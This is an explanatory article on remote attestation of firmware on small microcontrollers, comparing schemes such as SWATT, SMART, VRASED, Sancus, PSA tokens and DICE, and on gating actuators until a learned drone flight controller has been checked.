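# Remote attestation of controller software on small embedded devices, and its limits for learned controllers

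## What does it mean to check a controller before it acts?

Remote attestation is a security procedure in which a device gives another party cryptographic evidence of the software in its memory. The other party compares this evidence with what approved software would produce and decides whether to trust the device. The technique became well known on general-purpose computers with a dedicated security chip, and researchers have since adapted it to the much smaller computers inside drones, sensors and industrial machines. Software on those devices moves physical things, so anyone who relies on it has reason to check it before it moves anything.

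The controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for actuators. Sensors convert physical quantities such as acceleration or pressure into numbers, and actuators (motors, valves, heaters) convert numbers into physical effects. The controller runs a control loop in which it reads the sensors, computes a command, sends it to the actuators and starts again, often hundreds of times a second. On small machines the loop runs on a microcontroller, a single-chip computer with its own memory and connections to sensors and actuators. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) describes low-end microcontrollers as single-core chips that run at 1 to 48 MHz and address at most 128 KB of memory. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) puts the limits lower,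 at 16 MHz and 64 KB, of which 4 to 16 KB hold changing data. Such chips usually lack virtual memory, the mechanism that stops programs on a laptop from accessing one another's data.

A microcontroller's firmware is the software in its permanent memory. Manufacturers sometimes need to replace it to fix faults, and an attacker may find a way to replace it too. Compromised firmware can forge a sensor reading or report a movement that never happened. Putting all software in read-only memory would prevent these attacks, but as De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, it would also prevent legitimate updates. Attestation leaves the memory writable and lets an outside party detect changes to it.

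### Evidence and the parties to it

A cryptographic hash function reduces any amount of data to a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same one. Changing one bit of the firmware produces a quite different hash. The hash of a memory region therefore identifies its content, but receiving the right hash does not prove that the device computed it from its current memory, because malware could store a copy of the good firmware's hash and send that.

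To rule this out, the device computes its answer with a secret key. With a message authentication code (MAC), the device and the checking party share the key, and only a holder of the key can produce the right code for a given message. With a digital signature, only the device holds the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A recorded answer would still pass if someone replayed it, so the checking party opens each exchange with a challenge, a number it has never used before, which the device must include in the computation. Keeping the key away from a microcontroller's own compromised software is harder, and the attestation protocols in the next section differ mainly in how they do this.

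The prover is the device being checked, and the verifier is the party that judges its answer. A measurement is a hash or authentication code over a stated region of memory. The measurement becomes evidence once the device binds it to a fresh challenge and authenticates it with the device's key. The verifier checks whether the measurement matches a reference value, which is the measurement that approved software should produce.

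*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, calls the prover the "attester" and adds a relying party, which acts on the verifier's judgement. One machine can be both verifier and relying party. But every software update or configuration change produces a new hash, so verifiers have to maintain long lists of acceptable values, a weakness that *Things, Trouble, Trust* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues) calls brittleness. A relying party with a few kilobytes of memory is therefore better off getting a yes or no from a verifier whose key it knows.

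Some component on the prover has to compute the measurement, and the evidence is worthless if an attacker controls that component. Another component could measure it, but the chain has to end in one that nothing else measures. This last component is the root of trust, typically a small piece of unalterable code together with the hardware that protects the key. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. They also distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Attestation helps a party decide whether to trust a system but does not make the system more trustworthy.

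### Who checks whom

In the simpler arrangement, a device proves to a remote party which controller software it is running. An operator of delivery drones might ask each drone for this evidence before sending it a flight plan. The drone is the prover, a server is the verifier, and the operator's dispatch system is the relying party. Dispatch can withhold the flight plan or network access, but it cannot keep the motors off, because the microcontroller being checked also controls the motors, and corrupted firmware can start them regardless of the result.

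In the other arrangement, the actuator is a separate device that accepts no commands until the controller has passed the check. Birkholz and colleagues describe a version for critical infrastructure, where equipment attached to a power grid or a chemical plant accepts commands only from requesters that satisfy its policy. The controller is then the prover and the equipment is the relying party. On a drone, motor drivers with their own small processors would keep the rotors still until the flight controller had produced acceptable evidence.

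A refusal at the actuator has a physical effect, but the actuator then needs a processor, a key and a way to obtain the verdict. The controller can fetch the verdict from the verifier and present it to the actuator, or the actuator can take the controller's evidence and forward it to the verifier. An actuator that acts as its own verifier needs no third party, but it must store the reference values itself.

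People easily confuse attestation with secure boot. When a device with secure boot powers on, a small unalterable program runs first. It checks that the next program is authentic and starts it only if the check succeeds. That program may then check another in the same way. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes secure boot from remote attestation by where the check takes place: the platform itself enforces secure boot, while remote attestation lets outside parties verify the device's state.

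Secure boot sends no report, so a remote party learns nothing from it. If a drone's boot program accepts any firmware with the manufacturer's signature and does not check the version, it will start last year's release, which has a known security hole, as well as the current one. An operator who attests the drone can tell the two releases apart because their hashes differ. But a device that fails attestation keeps running unless a relying party can stop it.

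### A quadrotor that flies on a neural network

The running example is a small quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose microcontroller runs a neural network 500 times a second to set the motors. In each 2 ms step of the control loop, the chip has to read the sensors, estimate the aircraft's position and motion, run the network and send out the commands. Any security check on the same processor has to fit into the remaining time or wait until the aircraft is on the ground.

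A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps, carried out by units called neurons that are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training, usually in simulation, adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure of flight performance. Inference is one run of the trained network from input to output. When the output is an action, as here, engineers call the network a policy.

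The largest quadrotor networks tested in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) take twelve numbers for the aircraft's position, attitude and velocities, pass them through two inner ("hidden") layers of 32 neurons each, and output four rotor thrusts. A network of this shape has 1,604 trained numbers, including the constant that each neuron adds to its sum, and takes up about 6.4 kB at four bytes per number.

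The racing drone described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) is a real aircraft like the one in the example. Its network, which has three layers of 64 neurons, runs on the flight controller at 500 Hz and commands the motors directly. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. Its camera fed a larger companion computer, so the microcontroller held the controller but not all the software the flight depended on.

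*Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) reports running control algorithms at the same 500 Hz on a smaller machine, the Crazyflie 2.0, a research quadrotor with a 168 MHz microcontroller and 192 kB of memory. Those algorithms tuned a conventional controller, but *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) had already reported flying a learned policy on the same quadrotor model. One inference took about 0.8 ms, or 40% of a 2 ms step.

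More recent networks leave more room. Cao and colleagues wanted to find how small a policy can be and still fly safely. They converted forty policies to plain C and timed them on a development board with a 128 MHz Arm Cortex-M33, a common microcontroller core. Half balanced a pole on a cart and the other half flew a quadrotor. All had two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each.

Inference took between 10 and 259 µs and used 0.25 to 3.67 µJ of energy. The policies occupied 0.5 to 7.5 kB of permanent memory and at most 304 bytes of working memory. Across a thousand runs, each policy's inference time varied by less than 25 ns, because a network of fixed size performs the same operations whatever its inputs. The table shows the quadrotor policies that consist of a network alone. Dividing a policy's inference time by 2 ms gives the share of a 2 ms step it uses.

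| Neurons per hidden layer | Time per inference | Share of a 2 ms step | Permanent memory | Energy per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 µs | 1.0% | 824 B | 0.39 µJ |
| 4 | 29 µs | 1.4% | 1,028 B | 0.29 µJ |
| 8 | 52 µs | 2.6% | 1,524 B | 0.66 µJ |
| 16 | 109 µs | 5.4% | 2,868 B | 1.35 µJ |
| 32 | 256 µs | 12.8% | 7,096 B | 3.61 µJ |

Cao and colleagues report that every policy used less than 2.6% of its control period, but their loops ran at 50 and 100 Hz, with periods of 20 and 10 ms. At 500 Hz the slowest policy would take about 13% of the period. The timings were measured on a bench, not in flight, and their real quadrotor used a different chip, a 180 MHz STM32F427. The smallest networks in the table were also hard to train to fly safely. With two neurons per layer, training a network alone produced no quadrotor policy that passed the safety test in simulation, and with four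 neurons it succeeded only at 100 Hz.

Measurements on flight hardware support this. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) added a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons to PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and compiled its weights into the firmware. On a 460 MHz chip, inference took 93.4 µs and the whole control step took 137.6 µs. *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) used a network of 6,916 trained parameters to steady a soft-framed quadrotor after it hit a wall. Its longest cycle took 642 µs, about a third of a 2 ms step. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) flew ten different quadrotors with a single network of 2,084 trained parameters, which adapts to each aircraft in flight. The network used under 10% of the capacity of even the weakest of the ten processors.

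Memory is therefore not an obstacle, since a 7 kB policy would fit even on a 64 KB chip. Speed may be an obstacle, because the timings above come from processors running at 128 MHz or more, several times faster than the chips that much of the attestation research was designed for.

### Identity and behaviour

An attestation procedure treats the 7 kB of a policy like any other bytes. The prover measures them, and a match by the verifier establishes that the memory holds the approved network. This result is limited even for ordinary programs. Abera and colleagues observe that measuring stored software gives assurance about its integrity but none about its execution. Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) distinguish two further questions, whether a program computes a given function and whether that function is what the programmer intended.

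Engineers can work on both questions before they approve a hand-written controller. They can find the line that limits the aircraft's tilt and check that the limit is right, and the reference value then stands for code that somebody has read. The readable code in a learned controller is a few loops that multiply and add, and a good network and a dangerous one can share all of it and differ only in their weights. Nobody can tell from reading 1,604 numbers what the aircraft will do in a side wind, so approval has to rest largely on tests.

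Cao and colleagues found that a controller can pass a statistical test in simulation and still crash in flight. Some of their policies add a network's correction to the output of a conventional controller. These policies did best in simulation, where every network size passed a test designed to establish, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of the simulated scenarios would end in a safety violation or substandard performance. The best of them crashed on the real quadrotor at both 50 Hz and 100 Hz, while a policy consisting only of a network completed the course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between the real aircraft and the model used by the conventional controller.

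They did not attest the aircraft, but if they had, and the device had been intact, the evidence would have matched the reference value before each crash. Attestation identifies software, but identifying a learned controller reveals little about how it will behave.

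## How does a microcontroller prove which code it holds?

Most attestation designs for microcontrollers use the same short exchange and differ in how they stop malware on the chip from producing the expected answer.

### The basic exchange

Let K be a secret key that the prover and the verifier share, M the content of the memory region to be checked, and c the challenge.

1. The verifier picks a random c and sends it to the prover.
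2. The prover computes σ = MAC(K, c ‖ M), where ‖ joins two strings of bits end to end.
3. The prover returns σ.
4. The verifier takes its own copy of the approved firmware, M\*, computes MAC(K, c ‖ M\*) and accepts if the result equals σ.

The response σ changes with every challenge, so the verifier cannot look it up in a list and needs the whole approved image to recompute it. In a common variant, the device authenticates the challenge c together with a hash of its memory contents M, so the verifier needs only the approved hash.

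Without a fresh challenge, malware could replay an old answer. The challenge must also be unpredictable, or malware could compute future answers before it altered anything.

If malware could read K, it could compute the MAC over a saved copy of M\* instead of the real memory, or send K to an outside computer that holds such a copy.

The computation must also run without interruption. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor suspend one program and run another. Suppose the prover measures 64 KB from the lowest address upwards while malware is stored near the top. Halfway through, a timer interrupt lets the malware run, and it copies itself into the half already measured and restores the original bytes where it had been. Every byte was correct when the prover read it, so σ is correct even though the malware is still in memory. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote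 Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) adds that interrupts can expose intermediate values from which an attacker could learn about the key. It also considers direct memory access (DMA), in which a circuit moves data without involving the processor and could move malware during the measurement.

Some designs also require the verifier to authenticate its requests. Otherwise, anyone on the network could keep a device too busy with measurements to do its real work.

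### Attestation without a secret

Many devices already in use have no protected place to store K. Software-only schemes use no key and judge the prover by how long it takes to answer. *State-of-the-Art Software-Based Remote Attestation* (Ankergård, Dushku and Dragoni, 2021) describes thirteen of them, including SWATT, on which many of the others are modelled.

In SWATT, the challenge is the seed for a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long, random-looking sequence. The prover uses this sequence as a list of memory addresses, reads the content at each one and mixes it into a running checksum. The verifier repeats the calculation on its own copy of the firmware. It accepts the prover's checksum only if it matches its own and arrives within a fixed time.

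Malware that has overwritten part of the program can keep the original bytes elsewhere and redirect the reads to them. Because the order of the addresses is unpredictable, the malware has to test every address before reading it. For a memory of n addresses, SWATT makes about n ln n reads, or about 727,000 for 64 KB. If the extra test took three clock cycles, the tests would add about 2.2 million cycles, or about 0.27 s at 8 MHz.

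After n ln n reads, one address on average remains unread, so the guarantee is a little weaker than the claim by Ankergård and colleagues that the prover is likely to visit every address. But any particular byte has only about a 1 in n chance of being missed, and an attacker cannot tell in advance which bytes will go unread. Each step also depends on the one before, so several computers cannot share the work.

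Pioneer, published by Seshadri and colleagues in 2005, adapts the idea to machines with more memory and faster processors. A small verification program first computes a timed checksum of itself. It mixes the address of the current instruction and the address it is reading into the checksum, so the verifier can detect a copy of the program running from the wrong place. Once the verifier trusts the small program, that program hashes the application to be checked.

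Both schemes make demanding assumptions. Asokan and Paverd note in *Remote Attestation* that the verifier must know the prover's exact hardware, and that it is difficult to prove that no faster version of the checksum code exists. An attacker who found one could use the time saved to redirect reads. The prover must also have no outside help during the check. Without a secret, it cannot show that it did the work itself, so a faster computer could compute the answer for it. The link must also have a short, predictable delay, which in practice means a direct connection.

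Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, objected that such schemes fail even against malware acting alone. They presented two general attacks. One is a rootkit, malware designed to hide itself, that uses return-oriented programming, in which a series of addresses planted in data memory makes the processor run fragments of the legitimate program in an order the attacker has chosen. This defeats checks that cover only program memory, and software-only schemes rarely check data memory because the verifier cannot predict what it should contain. The other attack compresses the legitimate program to make room for malware. They also devised specific attacks on SWATT and the ICE family of schemes, and carried out all of the attacks on commodity sensors.

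Two of SWATT's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, published a rebuttal of the findings in 2010. Other researchers had already been changing the schemes. One approach fills unused memory with random data to leave malware no free space, but the program itself can usually still be compressed, which the compression attack exploits. Another sends the prover new, deliberately obscure checksum code for each check, so that an attacker has no time to analyse it. Ankergård and colleagues observe that this loosens the time limit but makes the verifier send more data, which burdens slow links and batteries.

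Later work on timing includes RealSWATT, which a dissertation by Surminski presents as the first software-only scheme for embedded systems with real-time deadlines. A timed check of the quadrotor is conceivable over a cable in the workshop. Over a radio link with variable delay, however, a strict time limit would reject uncompromised drones, and a loose one would give malware enough time to pass the check.

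### A key that only fixed code can read

*SMART* (El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) presents a design of the same name that adds just enough hardware to protect a key. Francillon and Perito, another of the designers, had earlier criticized software-only attestation. The measurement still runs as software on the main processor, but its code sits in read-only memory (ROM), where malware cannot alter it.

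The key has its own storage area. A small circuit checks the address of the current instruction and the address the processor is trying to read. If code outside the ROM tries to read the key, the circuit resets the chip. Malware can therefore call the ROM code that uses the key but can never read the key itself.

This rule alone would not stop an attacker from jumping into the middle of the ROM code, past the instructions that protect the key, and using the remaining fragments to extract it. SMART therefore resets the chip unless execution enters the ROM at its first instruction and leaves at its last. A reset during a measurement could leave traces of the key in working memory, so the hardware also erases that memory at every reset.

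The verifier starts a check by sending a challenge and the first and last addresses of the region to be measured. The ROM code turns off interrupts and computes an HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, over these parameters and the region's content. It stores the result, erases its temporary data and either returns to the application or, if the verifier requested it, jumps directly to the code it has just measured.

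El Defrawy and colleagues added SMART to open-source copies of two common microcontrollers, the 8-bit AVR and the 16-bit MSP430. They changed fewer than 200 lines of hardware description in each. Chip area grew by about 10%, mostly because of the ROM. Measuring 1 KB took 287 ms at 8 MHz.

The argument for SMART's security was informal and had a gap. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found in 2019 that the design assumes interrupts turn off instantly. An interrupt that arrived after the call to turn them off but before it took effect could expose the key. This mistake is easy to overlook in a review, which supports the researchers' case for checking such designs by machine.

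### A hardware monitor with machine-checked proofs

Their own design, VRASED, keeps the measurement code and the key in ROM and adds a hardware monitor. The monitor receives seven signals from the chip, including the address of the current instruction, the address of any memory access by the processor or by DMA, and the interrupt line. It has a single output, which resets the chip immediately. It triggers a reset in any of these cases:

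- Other code or DMA tries to read the key or the memory reserved for the measurement.
- Execution enters the measurement code anywhere but at its first instruction, or leaves it before the last.
- An interrupt or a DMA transfer occurs while the measurement code is running.
- The measurement code writes outside its reserved memory and the place for its result.

VRASED computes σ = HMAC(KDF(K, c), M), where KDF is a key derivation function that produces a one-time key from the key K and the challenge c. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define and prove two properties of this computation.

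Soundness means that the result describes the memory at a single moment. If the measurement code starts when the region holds M and the challenge is c, and the chip does not reset before the last instruction, then the output is the correct HMAC of M for c. The proof has to show that nothing can change the region during the measurement, which rules out moving malware between the two halves of memory.

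VRASED's security is defined by a game in which an attacker tries to make the device attest to content it does not hold. The attacker controls all the ordinary software, can change the measured region at will and can run the measurement code many times, but does not know K. After receiving a random challenge, the attacker wins by producing a valid σ for some content M that was not in the region when the measurement ran. VRASED is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

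The proof begins with a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, which confirmed in 0.28 s that the monitor obeys ten formal rules. A second tool confirmed that these rules, together with an HMAC program that other researchers had already verified, imply soundness and keep the key from all other software. The last step is a conventional cryptographic argument that anyone who could win the game could also forge an HMAC, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

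The proofs cover the monitor and the measurement code, but not physical attacks. They assume that the processor reports its signals correctly and that the compiler translates the code faithfully. Other researchers later found flaws in both VRASED and Sancus, a rival design, despite the arguments for their security.

The additional logic is small, though the published figures differ. The 2019 paper reports 6.6% more look-up tables (the small truth tables from which a programmable chip builds its logic) and 5.4% more registers (which hold its state) than the unmodified MSP430 core. In their 2024 overview, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues put the increases at about 2% and 4.5%.

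Memory may be a bigger constraint. VRASED needs about 4.5 KB of ROM and reserves 2.3 KB of working memory. The 2019 paper puts the reserved memory at about 3.5% of the MSP430's address space, but it is more than half of the working memory on the smallest chips in that family, which have only 4 KB. The paper also describes variants that reserve no working memory, in which the chip erases its working memory at every start. The simplest runs the HMAC twice to overwrite its traces, which takes twice as long.

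Measurement time is the larger difficulty for the quadrotor. VRASED took 450 ms to measure 4 KB at 8 MHz. At that rate, measuring the 7,096-byte policy from the previous section would take about 0.78 s, and a 500 Hz controller would miss about 390 steps. On a 128 MHz chip that needed the same number of cycles, the measurement would take 49 ms and the controller would miss 24 steps. The processor cannot respond to interrupts during the measurement, and any interrupt that got through would reset the flight controller. *ERASMUS*, a 2018 proposal for scheduling measurements differently, warns that measuring on request can harm safety-critical and real-time devices. The drone should therefore answer the challenge before take-off.

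Sancus computes the MAC in hardware, so it needs no trusted software. It divides the software into modules. When a module's protection is switched on, the processor derives a key from the module's code and its location in memory, and from then on prevents other software from changing that code. The module answers a challenge with a MAC under its own key, and altered code would have received a different key.

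The hardware makes Sancus faster. In the 2019 comparison, measuring 4 KB takes 1.3 million cycles on Sancus, 3.6 million on VRASED and 9.2 million on SMART. The SMART figure is four times its published result for 1 KB, so it counts the fixed start-up work four times. Extrapolating from SMART's three published timings gives about 8.4 million cycles, which is still the slowest of the three.

To reach this speed, Sancus adds about 12 times as many look-up tables as VRASED and 22 times as many registers. Its extra look-up tables equal roughly 80% of those in the original core. Its MAC is also shorter than VRASED's, which is 256 bits. On a chip that costs very little, VRASED is the more plausible addition if the device can tolerate stopping for the measurement.

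### What commercial chips offer

SMART, VRASED and Sancus all require changes inside the chip, so an engineer cannot add them to an off-the-shelf microcontroller. Arm's TrustZone-M is available in off-the-shelf chips. It divides a microcontroller into a Secure World and a Non-Secure World, each with its own memory and peripherals. Non-Secure code can call the Secure World only at designated entry points, much as SMART allows only one entry into its ROM. On the quadrotor, the flight controller and its network would run in the Non-Secure World, and the key and the attestation service would stay in the Secure World. Cao and colleagues timed their policies on the Cortex-M33, a core that can include TrustZone-M.

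Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) defines an attestation service for such chips. It works in these steps:

1. At start-up, the boot software hashes each firmware image and stores the results where Non-Secure code cannot alter them.
2. When a challenge arrives, the application passes it to the attestation service.
3. The service puts the challenge, the stored hashes and information about the device into a message called a token.
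4. It authenticates the token with a key specific to the device, usually by signing it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge and compares the hashes with its reference values.

Besides the hashes, the token contains identifiers for the individual device and its hardware design. It also contains the device's lifecycle state, such as whether it is in normal operation or open to a debugger. A verifier needs the lifecycle state because an engineer with a debugger can change a device even when all its firmware hashes are correct.

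The token's format is a version of the Entity Attestation Token, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2025 as RFC 9711. RFC 9783, an informational document from the same year, specifies the PSA version. RFC 9711 defines labelled statements, called claims, and ways to encode and authenticate them, but it does not prescribe how a device makes its measurements. A common format lets one verifier handle devices from several manufacturers, but devices that produce valid tokens may differ greatly in how secure their hardware is.

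VRASED reads the memory after the challenge arrives, whereas a PSA token normally contains hashes from the last start-up. A new challenge therefore proves that the token's signature is recent, but not that the hashes are. In return, the device can answer quickly because it doesn't have to read its firmware again. PSA's trusted computing base is also larger than VRASED's, because it includes the boot software and the Secure World's firmware, which manufacturers update like any other program.

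### Keys derived from the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the industry consortium Trusted Computing Group, needs less hardware. Skartsilas (2025), in *Asymmetric Attestation Protocol for Constrained IoT Devices*, traces it to work by England and colleagues, who showed that attestation at start-up needs little more than a secret that only the boot ROM can read. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes DICE as intended for 8- to 32-bit microcontrollers that run a simple operating system or none.

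DICE treats the software as a series of layers, each of which starts the next. A drone might have two layers above the ROM. L0 is a small boot program, and L1 is the flight firmware with the network's weights compiled into it. The manufacturer gives each device's chip its own random secret S. H is a hash function, and each derived secret is an HMAC of the next layer's hash.

1. After a reset, the ROM code hashes L0 and computes D0 = HMAC(S, H(L0)). It then locks S until the next reset, passes D0 to L0 and starts it.
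2. L0 derives a pair of signing keys from D0, which serves as the device's identity. The manufacturer has recorded the public key of this pair.
3. L0 hashes the flight firmware and computes D1 = HMAC(D0, H(L1)). From D1 it derives a second pair of keys, for attestation.
4. With its identity key, L0 signs a certificate that links the public attestation key to H(L1). It erases D0 and the private identity key, then passes D1 and the attestation keys to L1 and starts it.
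5. When the verifier sends a challenge, L1 signs it with the attestation key and returns the signature with the certificate.

The verifier checks that the certificate comes from a device it knows, that H(L1) matches a reference value, and that the signature on the challenge is valid under the key in the certificate.

If one byte of L1 changes, perhaps in a single weight, about half the bits of H(L1) flip, so D1 and the attestation keys become entirely different. L0 still signs the new certificate with the same identity key, so the verifier can tell that the drone is genuine but its firmware is unapproved. The altered firmware could present the old certificate, but it would not have the matching private key. It would need D0 or S to recreate that key, but L0 has erased D0 and the hardware has locked S.

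A changed byte in L0 has wider effects, as the table shows.

| Value | After a change in L1 | After a change in L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Device secret S | same | same |
| H(L0) | same | new |
| D0 and the identity keys | same | new |
| H(L1) | new | same |
| D1 and the attestation keys | new | new |

The verifier no longer recognises a device whose identity key has changed. This is the right outcome if an attacker has altered L0, but a legitimate update to L0 has the same effect, and the manufacturer then has to register the device again. This is a good reason to keep L0 small and update it rarely.

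Skartsilas built a DICE-based prototype on an STM32, a widely used family of microcontrollers, and attested it to a server. The public-key arithmetic would be slow on the smallest chips. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues cite about 9 million cycles for one optimised key exchange on an MSP430, or 1.1 s at 8 MHz, and generating keys and signing are similar operations. DICE also measures code only at start-up, so malware that enters a running device can pass the check, as the 2022 attack showed.

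MARS (Measurement and Attestation Roots) is another Trusted Computing Group specification for small devices. It follows the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip found in many laptops, but manufacturers can build its few functions into the microcontroller. A TPM keeps its measurements in registers that software can extend but cannot set freely. Asokan and Paverd give the rule as H_new = H(H_old ‖ m), where m is the latest measurement. Two layers with measurements m1 and m2 leave the value H(H(0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2), which other software cannot feasibly reach. The device signs this value together with the challenge. In MARS, as in a TPM, altered firmware therefore changes the signed value, whereas in DICE it changes the signing key.

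The table compares the main approaches. Its times are for a clock speed of 8 MHz.

| Approach | Hardware needed | What it measures, and when | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWATT, Pioneer | None | Program memory or one application, on request | About n ln n reads for SWATT | Needs exact timing and a prover without outside help |
| SMART | ROM, protected key, address checks, erasure at reset | A chosen region, on request | 10% more chip area; 287 ms for 1 KB | Informal security argument with a known gap |
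| VRASED | ROM, protected key, hardware monitor, reserved memory | A chosen region, on request | 2–6.6% more look-up tables, 4.5–5.4% more registers; 450 ms for 4 KB | Stops all other work during the measurement |
| Sancus | MAC and module protection in the processor | A module's code, when its protection starts | About 12 times VRASED's extra look-up tables; about 160 ms for 4 KB | Expensive for the cheapest chips |
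| TrustZone-M with PSA token | Secure World and a protected device key | Firmware images, at start-up | Usually one signature per request | Old measurements and a larger trusted computing base |
| DICE | Boot ROM and a secret that hardware can lock | Each boot layer, at start-up | Hashing and key generation at every start | Later malware can use the approved firmware's key |

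## How can an actuator be kept still until its controller has been checked?

Corrupted flight firmware can keep driving the rotors after it fails attestation, so the machine needs a gate between the controller and the motors. The gate must stay closed until it receives an authentic verdict that the firmware has passed, and the controller's software must have no way to open or bypass it.

On the quadrotor, the gate could be the processor in a motor driver, a separate chip on the signal lines or a protected part of the flight controller's own chip. In each case, the gate would get the result of the check from a verifier.

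### How the verdict reaches the actuator

RFC 9334, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes two ways to get the verifier's result to the relying party. In the passport model, the prover sends its evidence to the verifier, receives an authenticated result and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the prover sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

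In both models, the relying party need not understand the evidence. It needs only a key, public or shared, to check the result. The models differ in who must be able to reach the verifier. On a drone, the flight controller has the radio and a motor driver has only a wire to the flight controller, so the passport model suits the motor driver better. The exchange could run like this:

1. At power-on, the motor driver keeps its motor off and sends a fresh challenge to the flight controller.
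2. The flight controller's root of trust produces evidence bound to this challenge, and the flight controller sends it to the verifier by radio.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. If they match, it returns a result that contains the challenge and the flight controller's identity, authenticated with a key the motor driver can check.
4. The flight controller passes the result to the motor driver, which checks all three parts and begins to accept commands.

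A corrupted flight controller can discard these messages, but then the motor stays off. It could also send the challenge to a healthy drone and present that drone's result as its own. The identity in the result prevents this, provided that the motor driver can check it against the identity of its own flight controller.

A passport can go out of date because a prover may store a result and present it after its firmware has changed. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a working draft, calls the background-check model essential where maximum freshness matters. The motor driver's challenge removes most of this disadvantage, since the verifier must have issued the result after the challenge was created. But the drone must then reach the verifier at every start, and the IETF architecture lists an unreachable verifier among the ways the passport model can fail. A stored result with an expiry time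 would let the drone start without a connection, but the motor driver would need a trusted clock.

### Attestation over EDHOC

EDHOC (Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman over COSE), which the IETF standardised in 2024, is a compact protocol that lets two small devices authenticate each other and agree on a secret key. Its messages have optional fields for other security data. *Remote attestation over EDHOC* (Song and Selander, 2026) uses these fields to carry attestation data, so a device can authenticate itself and attest its software in one exchange. The July 2026 revision was still a working-group draft, although the group had planned to submit it for approval in March.

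The draft covers both models and lets either side be the prover. One of its four cases fits the motor driver, with a constrained device as the relying party in the passport model:

1. The constrained device asks the other side to attest itself.
2. The other side lists the verifiers from which it can obtain a result.
3. The device picks one it trusts and sends a challenge.
4. The other side returns the verifier's result.

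Song and Selander give the example of a small device that checks a server before sending it sensitive data. An actuator could use the same messages to check its controller before accepting commands. For the background-check model, they require the prover to sign its evidence together with a value derived from the current session, so that nobody can relay evidence from another session.

Under the draft, results carry a public-key signature, and public-key arithmetic is slow on these chips. *AuRA* (Song, Fedrecheski and colleagues, 2025) timed an earlier version on a small research robot with a 64 MHz Cortex-M33. The robot was the prover in the background-check model, and the relying party was a program on a nearby computer. The exchange took 5.51 s, including 2.05 s to sign the evidence and 1.53 s to hash the 520 kB firmware image. The three messages were 42, 59 and 223 bytes long. Attestation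 used about 1.9 kB of permanent memory and 1.5 kB of working memory on top of what EDHOC already used. The verdict in this design decides whether the robot may join the network, and nothing keeps its motors still until the verdict arrives.

These times are for cryptography done in software. Song and colleagues expected hardware support to make the cryptographic operations up to twice as fast. The gain was much larger in *M-AuRA*, a follow-up by Song, Lopez Perez and colleagues (2026), in which both sides attest. On the same type of chip, mutual attestation took 10.46 s in software and 0.43 s with hardware acceleration. Either delay is tolerable before take-off but too long for a 2 ms control step.

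### A guard on the signal lines

*The SA4P Framework* (De Vaere, Stöger and colleagues, 2024) describes Sensing and Actuation as a Privilege (SA4P), a system that controls when software on a small device can use the device's sensors and actuators. A small trusted component, the peripheral guard, sits between the software and this hardware and blocks all access by default. A trusted server, the deployment manager, decides which requests to grant. SA4P is meant for homes, offices and hotel rooms, and its developers demonstrated it on an electric door lock.

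Before first use, the owner pairs the guard with the manager by scanning a code printed on the device and pressing a button. The guard and the manager then agree on two secret keys, K₁ for messages from the guard and K₂ for messages to it. A remote attacker cannot press the button and so cannot pair the guard with a different manager. Each request for access then runs as follows, leaving out some fixed labels:

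1. The device's software asks the guard for access. The guard forms a challenge q from a counter and the type of access, and computes t = MAC(K₁, q).
2. The device's software forwards q and t to the manager.
3. The manager checks t, checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, and applies its policy.
4. To grant the request, the manager picks a random number r and returns r and t with the code MAC(K₂, r ‖ t).
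5. The guard checks this code. If it is correct and arrives within 20 ms of the challenge, the guard opens access for 10 s.

The guard needs no network connection of its own, because the untrusted software carries the messages. If that software drops them, the only effect is that it can't access the actuator.

The chip's permanent memory is rated for at least 10,000 writes. If the counter were saved there at every request, five requests a day would use up those writes in a little over five years. De Vaere and colleagues therefore keep the request count in working memory and permanently store only the number of restarts. The combination of the two numbers still never repeats.

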